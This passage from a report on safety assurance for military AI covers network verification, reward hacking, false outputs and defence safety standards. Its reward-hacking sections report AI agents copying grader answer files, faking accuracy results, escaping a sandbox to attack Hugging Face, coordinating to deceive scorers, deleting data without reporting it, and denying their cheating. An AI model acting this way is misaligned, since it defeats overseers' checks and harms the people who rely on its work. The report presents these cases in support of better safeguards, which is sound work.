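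The largest network in the 2026 competition was still VGG16, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as the largest language model in the poisoning experiments described earlier. α,β-CROWN won again. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network so that its ranges stay narrow, but it then becomes less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe some of the best networks of this kind:

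| Image collection and largest change | Ordinary accuracy | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 out of 255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 out of 255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 out of 255 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

By comparison, RobustBench's most robust CIFAR-10 model has an ordinary accuracy of 93.6 percent. A developer who wants a proof at 8 out of 255 therefore loses far more accuracy than one who settles for resisting known attacks. The proofs are also slow. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5 percent of 60,000 checks.

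### Use in aviation certification

Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, supplied the part-life networks in the first table because regulators require high-assurance methods for safety-critical aircraft functions. One type of property limits how much the estimate of part life may change when some sensor readings change by 5 to 40 percent. Others require the estimate to stay within an expected range under stated conditions. Collins and the European aviation regulator, EASA, published a joint report on high-assurance methods in April 2023.

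This is groundwork for certification. Neither competition report names an aircraft function that a regulator has approved on the basis of such a proof.

### Proofs that are wrong

Verification tools are programs and can have bugs. To test for this, the 2025 competition included a set of 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample. The winner found all 50 counterexamples, but the tool that came second overall reported false proofs for 12 of the problems, and another tool did so for 18. The organisers counted these false proofs as errors only when they allowed for tiny rounding differences, so some of the counterexamples may have been very slight violations.

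Rounding is another problem, because the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while computers round every result. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore specified in 2026 which software must be used to check counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues concede that this rule cannot settle cases very close to the boundary.

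For a safety-critical system, engineers should at least run two different tools and leave a margin larger than the rounding error. Kaulen and colleagues want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

### Why nobody can prove that a network detects every person

To prove that the supply vehicle's network detects every person, engineers would need to define $X$, the set of all images that show a person, and nobody can write that definition. They can instead prove that small changes to particular photographs do not change the network's output.

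Even 10,000 such proofs would cover very little of what the vehicle encounters. If a proof allows each pixel value to change by at most 2 out of 255, it no longer applies when a cloud dims a pixel from 200 to 196 or a soldier takes one step to the left. The proof also assumes that the network's output for the original photograph was correct, which a person has to check.

Researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes mathematically. One set of competition problems uses a detailed 3D scan of indoor rooms to calculate how each pixel changes when the camera moves. In 2025 the winning tool found proofs for 94 of the 100 problems and counterexamples for five. But the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a vehicle at walking pace covers in less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

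Another approach uses an image-generating network to supply the input to the network under test. In one example, the generator draws the road ahead from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle in front and four that control the surroundings. Engineers can then check whether the network under test estimates the distance correctly for every combination of those numbers within a small range. In 2025, several tools settled all 21 problems of this kind, proving nine and finding counterexamples to the other 12.

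This is closer to what engineers want to know, and the counterexamples are useful even if the generator is flawed. The proofs are less useful because they cover only the images the generator can produce, which may not include fog or a kneeling soldier. Testing whether the generator is realistic raises all the difficulties of testing a simulator.

Some researchers hope to go much further and prove that whole AI systems are safe, using a mathematical model of the world. This approach is called "Guaranteed Safe AI". Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative, and their doubt seems justified for systems that rely on cameras. AI may well make proofs faster to find, as Vibecheck suggests, but the proofs also need a correct description of the world, which is still missing.

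### Controllers with a few inputs

Proofs are much more useful when a network's inputs are physical quantities such as speed and distance, because engineers write safety requirements in the same terms. Suppose a small network controls the supply vehicle's brakes based on the vehicle's speed and its distance to the nearest object. Engineers can try to prove that, at every speed up to 16 m/s, the network commands full braking whenever the object is closer than the vehicle's stopping distance. They can widen the input ranges to allow for sensor error. A successful proof covers every combination of speed and distance in those ranges, including ones that no test driver would think to try.

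Researchers also check the controller and the vehicle together, because a single correct command does not guarantee a safe journey. One of the 12 problems that Sasaki and colleagues describe concerns a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. Two cars start 79 to 100 metres apart at about 30 m/s, and the one in front suddenly slows down. The task is to prove that for five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. The controller makes 50 decisions in that time, and the ranges widen from one decision to the next, much as they do from layer to layer.

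In another problem, networks tell a pilot to climb or descend, and the task is to determine whether the aircraft can ever come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of another. A proof would apply only if the other aircraft flies level and the pilot follows the advice within set limits, so it would not cover a pilot who hesitates.

Engineers can repeat proofs for small controllers automatically after every update, which is a big advantage over tests. All 186 ACAS Xu checks, at 116 seconds each, take at most six hours on one computer, whereas a new version of the supply vehicle's software might need 30,000 new trials.

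Kroll and Berzins recommended more research into range-based methods before the military included them in its safety guidelines. That is still good advice for neural networks that process camera images, but the tools are now good enough for a controller with five inputs that a developer should have to explain why there is no proof. If the proof fails, a verified fallback or a shield can still keep the vehicle safe.

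## Wrong training objectives and false outputs in agents and language models

A proof that a controller meets its requirement is of little use if the requirement omits something important. Training has the same weakness, because the algorithm optimises whatever measure the developers chose. The naval team found no effective way to detect a faulty objective. Language models can also state falsehoods fluently, partly because their training has rewarded guessing. The team's list of hazards did not cover this.

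### How a patrol drone scores points without guarding anything

Suppose an army trains a drone to guard a base at night and gives it one point each time its camera detects a person. Over many simulated nights, the training algorithm tries three flight patterns, with these invented results per night:

| Flight pattern | Detections | Different people detected | Confirmed intruders | Intruders who get in unseen |
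|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the fence | 20 | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Hovering over the main gate | 400 | 90 | 0 | 2 |
| Waiting out of sight inside the fence | 10 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The army wants the last column to be zero, so the drone should fly along the fence. The algorithm instead picks the gate, where the same sentries walk in and out of view all night. If the developers count each person only once, the algorithm still picks the gate because 90 workers pass through it. If they count only intruders whom a guard confirms, the drone learns to wait out of sight, because a visible drone scares most intruders away, which is good for the base but leaves fewer to detect.

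Let $\hat R(\pi)$ be the score for a behaviour $\pi$, and $R(\pi)$ its value to the army. Training looks for

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi \hat R(\pi)$$

and the army loses $R(\pi^*)-R(\hat\pi)$, where $\pi^*$ is the behaviour it would have preferred. Better training usually reduces ordinary errors, but it can make this loss bigger. A weak algorithm might never discover the gate.

Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the measurement. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent it. An automatic program called a grader often scores an AI agent's work, and an agent with access to a computer may be able to tamper with the grader or look up the answers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.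 *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

### Constraints and instructions

Developers can add a constraint to the objective:

$$\max_\pi \hat R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d$$

For the drone, $C$ could be the number of times a section of fence goes unvisited for more than 30 minutes, and $d$ could be zero. Of the three patterns, only flying along the fence then qualifies.

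A penalty is weaker than a constraint because the penalised behaviour can still score higher than the intended one. If the drone earns 380 more points by hovering over the gate than by flying along the fence, losing 10 points for each of 30 missed visits still leaves it 80 points better off hovering. Having a conventional autopilot fly the circuit while the network controls only the camera removes that choice.

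Thaman (2026) tested such restrictions on AI agents in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. In one task, an agent had to pick out certain entries from a large log file, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 finished in two steps by finding a file of answers meant for the grader and copying them. Blocking access to such files, along with other simple changes, cut cheating by 88 percent, from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, and the agents completed just as many tasks.

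The 13 models' cheating rates ranged from zero (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9 percent (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). But each model attempted only 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so by the $3/p$ rule a perfect record shows only that the rate is below about 4 percent. Models that hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions, which is worrying for safety-critical work because the hard cases there are usually the dangerous ones.

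Telling an agent not to cheat also helps, but less reliably than having the operating system block its access to files, because the agent can ignore an instruction. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises. With no instruction about cheating, they cheated in 33.0 percent of runs. A list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating meant failure cut this to 8.5 percent. But four models showed signs of cheating more under some instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

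Constraints would be necessary even if the objective were perfect. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to AI developers who treat a system as safe because it does what they intended. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a self-driving car must get into the correct lane before a turn, but it also needs a separate safety rule against changing lanes when this would force other drivers to brake or swerve hard. Likewise, a drone that guards the fence as the army intended can still fly into a soldier.

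### Attacking the reward before training starts

Developers can look for flaws in a reward by trying to exploit it themselves. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates this with three language-model agents:

1. A "hacker" tries to pass the grader's checks without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" changes the checks to block the trick.
3. A "solver" confirms that an honest solution still passes.

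The cycle repeats because blocking one trick often exposes another. The solver is necessary because a grader that rejected everything would also block every trick. Such a hacker would probably have found the main gate long before the drone flew over a real base. The hacker would have had more trouble with the drone that waits out of sight, because somebody first has to realise that a visible drone deters intruders and build that into the simulator.

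The method also depends on the hacker being at least as resourceful as the system developers will train. A much more capable agent may find tricks that the hacker missed.

### Whether the model follows its grader

Testing the finished system in varied situations should reveal a faulty objective when the behaviour that scores well differs from what the developers intended. A test on a night when the gate is closed will expose a drone that has learned to hover over the gate. For programming tasks, developers often use extra tests that the agent hasn't seen, but Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that these added very little to other ways of detecting cheating.

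A harder case is a model that has learned to work out what its grader rewards and then do it. If the grader rewards honesty, such a model behaves exactly like an honest one. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart by changing what the model believes. The study used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

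The researchers generated thousands of fictional memos, articles and papers in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means while the company's leaders demand honesty. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task in which each had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool but had an incentive to use it anyway.

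| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result. An evaluator who saw only the 9 percent figure would have thought the late version was fairly honest, even though its honesty depended mostly on what it expected the grader to reward.

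Højmark and colleagues also checked the method by training models to please a known party, such as users or the company's leaders, and testing whether the method could identify that party. It usually did, but less reliably for models that had learned to please users. The main results are harder to apply to commercial products, because developers normally add safety training before release. The experiment provides evidence that this kind of training can make a model follow its grader, but weaker evidence of how often released models do so.

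### Reviewing what the system did

People can also watch the system's behaviour and judge whether it is what they wanted. A guard watching a replay of one night would notice a drone parked over the gate, but might think the drone that waits out of sight was behaving sensibly.

Reviewers have to check the record of an AI agent's actions, because the agent's account of them is unreliable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. In one test, which a setup mistake had made impossible,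 a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's systems.

A second model can search long records for suspicious actions. Gabor and colleagues found this highly effective in clear-cut cases. AISI combines such a monitor with human reviewers but treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some attempts.

### How often the newest agents cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models on ordinary computer tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It ran each model through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others that Faisal reports.

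| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be due to chance, so a buyer can greatly reduce this hazard by choosing carefully. Small differences are less reliable, because each model's rate is uncertain. For example, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

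Even the lowest rate is high by the standards of safety engineering. If it carried over to an agent that does 50 tasks a day in a supply depot, the agent would cheat about once every two and a half days. The rate also applies to only one model and has to be measured again for the next, which is awkward for a military that wants new models within 30 days of release.

None of these tests involved a vehicle, a weapon or a power station. The agents worked on computers, often with a shortcut available, and the rate of cheating presumably depends on how easy and rewarding the shortcut is. A cooling-plant agent that can only choose between four pump settings has fewer opportunities to cheat than one with full access to the control network. However, someone can usually check the answer to a computer task. AISI expects cheating to be especially dangerous where success is hard to verify or where mistakes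 have severe consequences, as in military decision-making.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) presents small cheats as a warning of bigger ones. Faisal offers some support for this, citing Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But a buyer cannot use the claim to convert a 4 percent cheating rate on office tasks into an accident rate for a drone.

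Reports from real use do not give a rate either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 6 percent of them as reward hacking and 17 percent as destructive actions, and rated 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints or knows how many tasks went well, but the complaints show that such behaviour also occurs outside tests.

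### Why language models state falsehoods

A language model is trained to produce likely text, and a false sentence can be as likely as a true one. If its training data didn't include the range of an obscure missile, the model can still produce a plausible number in the right units when someone asks for it. It may give a different number if someone asks again.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that false outputs are partly due to a faulty objective. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a 30 percent chance of being right, it earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so developers who train for high scores end up with a model that guesses.

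They suggest subtracting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{that is, when } p>t$$

A threshold of 90 percent requires a penalty of nine points for a wrong answer. The right threshold depends on the use. A planner who wants ideas for a route can accept a low threshold, but an operator who asks for the maximum pressure of a boiler can't.

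Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, some models invented details up to 94 percent of the time. These results are old, and the models had to answer from memory, so current models with access to documents should do much better. But the wide range is a good reason to test a model on the task it will do.

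### What the mitigations change

Developers have several ways to reduce false outputs. The measurements below come from models from 2023 to 2025, so the changes are more informative than the absolute levels.

| Mitigation | Test | False outputs without it | False outputs with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of sources | Legal research questions | 43% of answers | 17–33% of answers | One tool gave incomplete answers to over 60% of questions |
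| Checking each item separately | Lists of people who fit a description | 2.95 false names per question | 0.68 | Correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38 |
| Abstention | Hard factual questions | 75% of questions | 26% of questions | Correct answers fell from 24% to 22% |

With retrieval, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested commercial legal tools that use retrieval and compared them with GPT-4 without it. The tools still made things up in at least a sixth of their answers. A search can return the wrong document, and the model can misread the right one. The model can also accurately repeat an outdated record, as one summarising the old database entry for the school in Minab would have done. However, an answer with a source takes much less time to check.

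A model can also check answers for errors. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala and colleagues had a model draft an answer, turn each claim into a separate question, and answer those questions without access to the draft. This removed more than three quarters of the false names but also about a third of the correct ones. A different model might find mistakes that the first one missed, though language models tend to make the same errors. Checking is easier when the model has the source documents and only has to determine whether they support each sentence.

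Inconsistent answers can be a sign that a language model is wrong. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, asked a model the same question several times and measured how much the meaning of its answers varied. A random wrong answer scored higher on this measure than a random correct one 79 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a simpler measure that ignored meaning. The method will not catch an error that the model repeats every time, such as a false range it has learned for the missile.

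The figures for abstention come from OpenAI's comparison of o4-mini, which almost always answered, with gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer 52 percent of the questions. Declining removed about two thirds of the errors and very few of the correct answers, although the two models differ in other ways too. The questions were chosen to be difficult, and more than half of the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini gave were still wrong. When a model declines to answer, the operator needs another source of information, such as a manual or an engineer on call.

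Output filters are conventional programs that reject answers that break a fixed rule. They are good at stopping impossible answers but poor at stopping wrong answers that are plausible. If an army has only 40 depots, a filter will always catch a supply plan that sends fuel to Depot 47, but not one that sends it to Depot 31 instead of Depot 13.

Restricting permissions leaves the error rate unchanged but limits the harm. An assistant that can only draft an order does less damage than one that can send it, whether the cause is a mistake or a prompt injection. However, the restriction has to work in practice. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to have no access to the outside world.

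Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety threshold because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They are right that a system can make fewer mistakes than a tired analyst and still be unsafe. But human analysts make mistakes too, and comparing error rates is still useful to a commander who has to choose between a summary by a person and one by a model.

### AI-written code in safety-critical software

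Language models also write software, and here the position is better than for summaries. The established checks examine the program and do not depend on who wrote it:

| Check | What it does | Weakness with AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Run the program on chosen inputs | The AI may fit the code to the tests, or write tests with the same mistake |
| Static analysis | Searches the code for known kinds of error without running it | Misses code that is well formed but does the wrong thing |
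| Human review | A second engineer reads the code | Large volumes of tidy-looking code encourage skimming |
| Proof | Shows that the program meets its specification on every input | The specification may be wrong or too weak |

The first weakness has appeared in experiments. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a prediction model. It read the checking program, found that the program never opened the finished model, and submitted an empty file with made-up accuracy figures. The agents in Vaid's experiments likewise wrote code to satisfy a faulty test. For safety-critical code, someone other than the AI should therefore write the acceptance tests and keep them where the AI can't read them.

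Studies of ordinary software written by language models have found many defects. Veracode, which sells security testing, gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*, and 45 percent of the solutions contained a known type of security flaw. Veracode chose tasks in which such a flaw was possible, so the share in everyday code should be lower. In *BaxBench* (2025), Vero, Mündler and colleagues asked models to write the server side of web applications. The best model wrote correct programs for 62 percent of the tasks. On average, the researchers could break into about half of the programs that passed the tests for correct behaviour, so passing such tests is weak evidence of security.

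CodeRabbit, a maker of AI review software, compared 470 proposed changes to open-source projects in December 2025. It found an average of 10.8 problems in each AI-assisted change and 6.5 in each human one. The company counted the problems with its own tool, and the count includes matters of style as well as serious bugs.

These studies looked mainly at web and business software written by older models, so they can't give a defect rate for flight software written in 2026. They do support keeping every check that applies to human programmers. Skipping a check because the AI is usually right would need evidence from the same kind of software.

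Proofs look especially promising because AI can write them too. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in one programming language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third. The proof checker rejects the failed attempts, so in that sense they are harmless.

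But engineers still have to get the specification right. Suppose it requires the supply vehicle's controller to brake fully whenever an obstacle is nearer than the stopping distance. A program that brakes all the time meets this requirement, and its proof is valid. An AI that writes both the program and the specification could make its task easier by writing a weak specification like this one, so people should write the specification or at least review it carefully.

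### Bounding text and checking it cheaply

A language model's output is harder to test and filter than a steering command, which is a single number. If the wheels can turn 30 degrees either way, engineers can test every whole degree with 61 trials at each speed, and a conventional program can reject any angle that would tip the vehicle over. A 100-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about $10^{470}$ possible versions. Most are nonsense, but nobody can list the dangerous ones. "The bridge is safe for tanks" and "The bridge is unsafe for tanks" differ by two letters, and which one is harmful depends on whether the bridge can carry tanks.

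The effect of a message also depends on who reads it and what they do next. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have no defined operating conditions, so they have too many possible uses for anyone to assess the risk. Khlaaf proposes defining an operational design domain for each use, as carmakers do. Developers can restrict the model further by making it choose from a fixed list. A planning model that must select one of 12 surveyed routes can still choose a bad one, but it can't send a convoy over a bridge that isn't on any of them.

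A high error rate is tolerable where a check is cheap and reliable. Suppose a model's proposals are correct with probability $q$, and a checker accepts every correct proposal but also a share $a$ of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, the share of accepted proposals that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,a}{q+(1-q)\,a}$$

If only one proposal in five is correct and the checker lets through one wrong proposal in 1,000, about 0.4 percent of accepted proposals are wrong, and each accepted proposal takes roughly five attempts. If the checker lets through one wrong proposal in ten, 29 percent of accepted proposals are wrong. The checker therefore matters far more than the model. Outputs that are easy to check include proofs, timetables that must avoid clashes, and quotations that software can look up in the source.

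If a model can try repeatedly, it may also eventually produce an error that a weak checker misses. If developers then train the model on the accepted proposals, they will reinforce such errors, much as training taught the drone to hover over the gate.

Intelligence summaries are among the hardest outputs to check. Software can compare each sentence with the original reports, but every sentence may be true even if the summary leaves out the one report that warns of an ambush. Somebody has to read the reports to find the omission, and the summary was meant to save them that work.

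## Safety standards, safety cases and military release rules

No mitigation removes all the risk, so someone has to decide whether the army may use the supply vehicle despite the remaining risk. Safety standards set out how engineers should prepare that decision and how officials should make it. The US military's main safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from 2012 and was written with conventional software in mind.

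### How a hazard becomes a requirement

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* aims to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the risk from the rest. Engineers who follow it list a system's hazards, rate each one, choose mitigations, check that these work, and ask an official to accept the remaining risk.

Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, and any hazard that could kill someone is catastrophic. Probability covers the vehicle's whole life. Harm is "probable" if its chance in that time is 1 to 10 percent, "remote" if the chance is between one in a million and one in 1,000, and "improbable" if it is lower.

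Suppose the vehicle makes 26,000 trips in ten years, injures someone once in 200,000 trips as in the earlier invented example, and kills one in ten of the people it injures. The standard would then give these ratings:

| Design | Chance of killing someone in ten years | Probability level | Risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1 in 77 | Probable | High | The service's top acquisition official |
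| Safeguards that prevent 99% of deaths | 1 in 7,700 | Remote | Serious | The executive over a group of programmes |
| Safeguards that prevent 99.999% of deaths | 1 in 7.7 million | Improbable | Medium | The programme manager |

To lower a risk from high to serious, engineers write requirements, such as that the rangefinder must trigger full braking for any object taller than 20 cm within the stopping distance. The standard ranks design changes as the best option, followed by added devices, warnings, and then training and procedures. That order seems right, given how bad supervisors are at staying alert.

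The ratings are coarse. "Remote" covers a thousandfold range, so a vehicle with a 1 in 1,100 chance of killing someone gets the same rating as one with a 1 in 900,000 chance. Nobody can check the middle row by driving, because it implies one death in 200 million trips, and by the $3/p$ rule, confirming that rate would take 600 million trips without a death. The rating therefore depends on calculation and judgement.

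### Grading software by how much it controls

MIL-STD-882E accepts that engineers rarely know how often a program will fail. For software, it replaces probability with the degree of control the program has, and it demands more thorough checks of programs with more control. For a failure that could kill someone, the grades work like this:

| Degree of control | Example on the supply vehicle | Checks required |
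|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The network alone decides when to brake | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety tests |
| Semi-autonomous | The network drives, but an independent rangefinder has time to stop the vehicle | The same |
| Redundant and fault-tolerant | An operator must confirm each move, and independent devices guard against each hazard | The same, without analysis of the code |
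| Influential | The network marks people on a screen for a driver who can also see the road | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety tests |
| No safety impact | The network counts crates | None |

These checks don't suit a learned component, because its behaviour depends on its parameters. The code that runs a neural network is a short program that multiplies and adds, and much the same lines run whether the image shows a soldier or a crate. An inspector could approve every line without finding out how the network classifies a kneeling soldier.

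The table also gives developers an incentive to put a person in the loop, because an operator who confirms each move can help lower the grade. However, the standard does not specify how many bad moves the operator has to reject.

The Pentagon has been revising its safety standard MIL-STD-882E since 2021. In a presentation titled *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They said that the Air Force would publish 882F if the Pentagon's standards council agreed, and leave further changes to 882G. The Pentagon's AI office belongs to the group, but the presentation contains no requirements for AI. The current edition still seems to be *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (Department of Defense, 2023), which the Pentagon issued as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm.

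*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes an initiative by the Army's aviation and missile safety office. Because some offices are already acting on their own, a contractor who works with several services may face several versions of the risk assessment method.

### What newer rules ask of learned components

Other bodies have written rules or guidance for AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469 on AI and functional safety, and ISO published PAS 8800 for road vehicles. The European and US aviation regulators, EASA and the FAA, are working out how to certify learned components. The UK Ministry of Defence must follow its own *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), and the US Department of Defense must follow its own *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive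 3000.09, 2023).

| Document | Date and force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | January 2024; guidance only | Sort AI by its role in safety and by whether known methods can check it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024; voluntary and provisional | Safety requirements for the AI, controlled data sets, a safety argument, monitoring in use |
| EASA's AI proposal | November 2025; draft for consultation | Evidence about the data, the training and performance on new inputs |
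| FAA's AI roadmap | July 2024; a plan | Gradual introduction; separate treatment of models that keep learning in use |
| JSP 936 | November 2024; mandatory | Named senior officers, ethical risk assessments, checks throughout the system's life |
| Directive 3000.09 | January 2023; mandatory | Senior review, realistic tests and human judgement over the use of force |

TR 5469 puts AI technology in class I if existing safety standards are enough to check it, in class II if extra methods can fill the gaps, and in class III if no known methods can. A brake controller with two inputs might qualify for class I, while a network that detects people would be in class II at best. A developer can't get a class III component approved by following the report, but can use the classification to find this out before building a vehicle around the component.

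For the most critical conventional flight software, developers must show that their tests exercised every decision in the code. A neural network can come close to passing this check with a handful of images, because nearly all of its code runs for every image, so aviation needed a replacement. EASA's is "learning assurance", in which developers show that the data cover the operational design domain and that the model performs well on data it hasn't seen. This is a better check, but developers face the same shortage of test data as everyone else.

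JSP 936 is mandatory, but the UK Ministry of Defence calls it an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that can't comply yet should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry promises a review at least every two years, so one was due by November 2026.

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, but does not ban them. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, the 2012 edition did not use the phrase "human in the loop". It required a rigorous senior review unless the weapon met an exemption. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 edition added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits.

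The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who sends drones against a particular formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. It is also unclear how the directive classifies AI agents that plan attacks but don't fire weapons. An unarmed supply vehicle can also kill people, although it is not a weapon.

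None of these documents gives a general figure for how often a learned component may be wrong. They mostly tell developers to produce an argument and leave an assessor to judge whether it is good enough.

### Safety cases and defeaters

Such an argument is called a safety case. It breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Suppose the developers claim that the supply vehicle, limited to 5 m/s, will stop before it hits anyone in the depot. They argue that this follows from three supporting claims:

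| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The rangefinder detects anyone within 10 m | 3,000 trials with dummies and no misses | All the dummies stood upright |
| The vehicle stops within 6 m | 50 braking tests | The tests were on dry tarmac, and the depot has wet gravel |
| The brakes work if the network's computer crashes | Wiring diagrams | A technician has since connected both to one power supply |

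The last column lists defeaters, which are reasons part of an argument may fail. They are useful because the developers can respond to them. With the wet-gravel braking figure used earlier, the vehicle needs about 9 m to stop, so the 6 m claim is false. But 9 m is still within the rangefinder's 10 m range, so the developers can keep the main claim if they correct the stopping distance. They also need to rewire the shared power supply and run new trials to address the use of upright dummies.

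*Eliminative Argumentation* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2015), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, distinguishes three kinds of defeater. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as the upright dummies do. A rebutting defeater is direct evidence that a claim is false, such as a log entry that shows the vehicle touching a worker. An undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion could be false even if the evidence is sound. For example, if someone steps out from behind a container 3 m ahead, the vehicle will hit them even if all three supporting claims are true.

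*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar and colleagues, 2025) sorted defeaters from 20 years of publications into seven broad categories. Such a list helps reviewers look for problems the developers overlooked. For learned components, the obvious entries are test data that don't match real use, tests of an older version of the model, and a monitor trained on the same data as the network it checks.

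People can also use a safety case to persuade themselves that a system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case's writers had begun by assuming the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They missed the danger that destroyed it and left about 40 percent of the hazards open. Searching for defeaters is meant to counter that attitude, but it depends on people wanting to find them.

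### Whether standards and audits reduce accidents

Strict standards have probably contributed to the excellent safety record of airliners. Nobody can say how much, because training, maintenance and accident investigation improved at the same time.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show that if the aviation process rates a hazard's severity too low at the start, every later check is too lenient. The software that pushed the nose down met its requirements, but Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly. The NTSB criticised that assumption in 2019.

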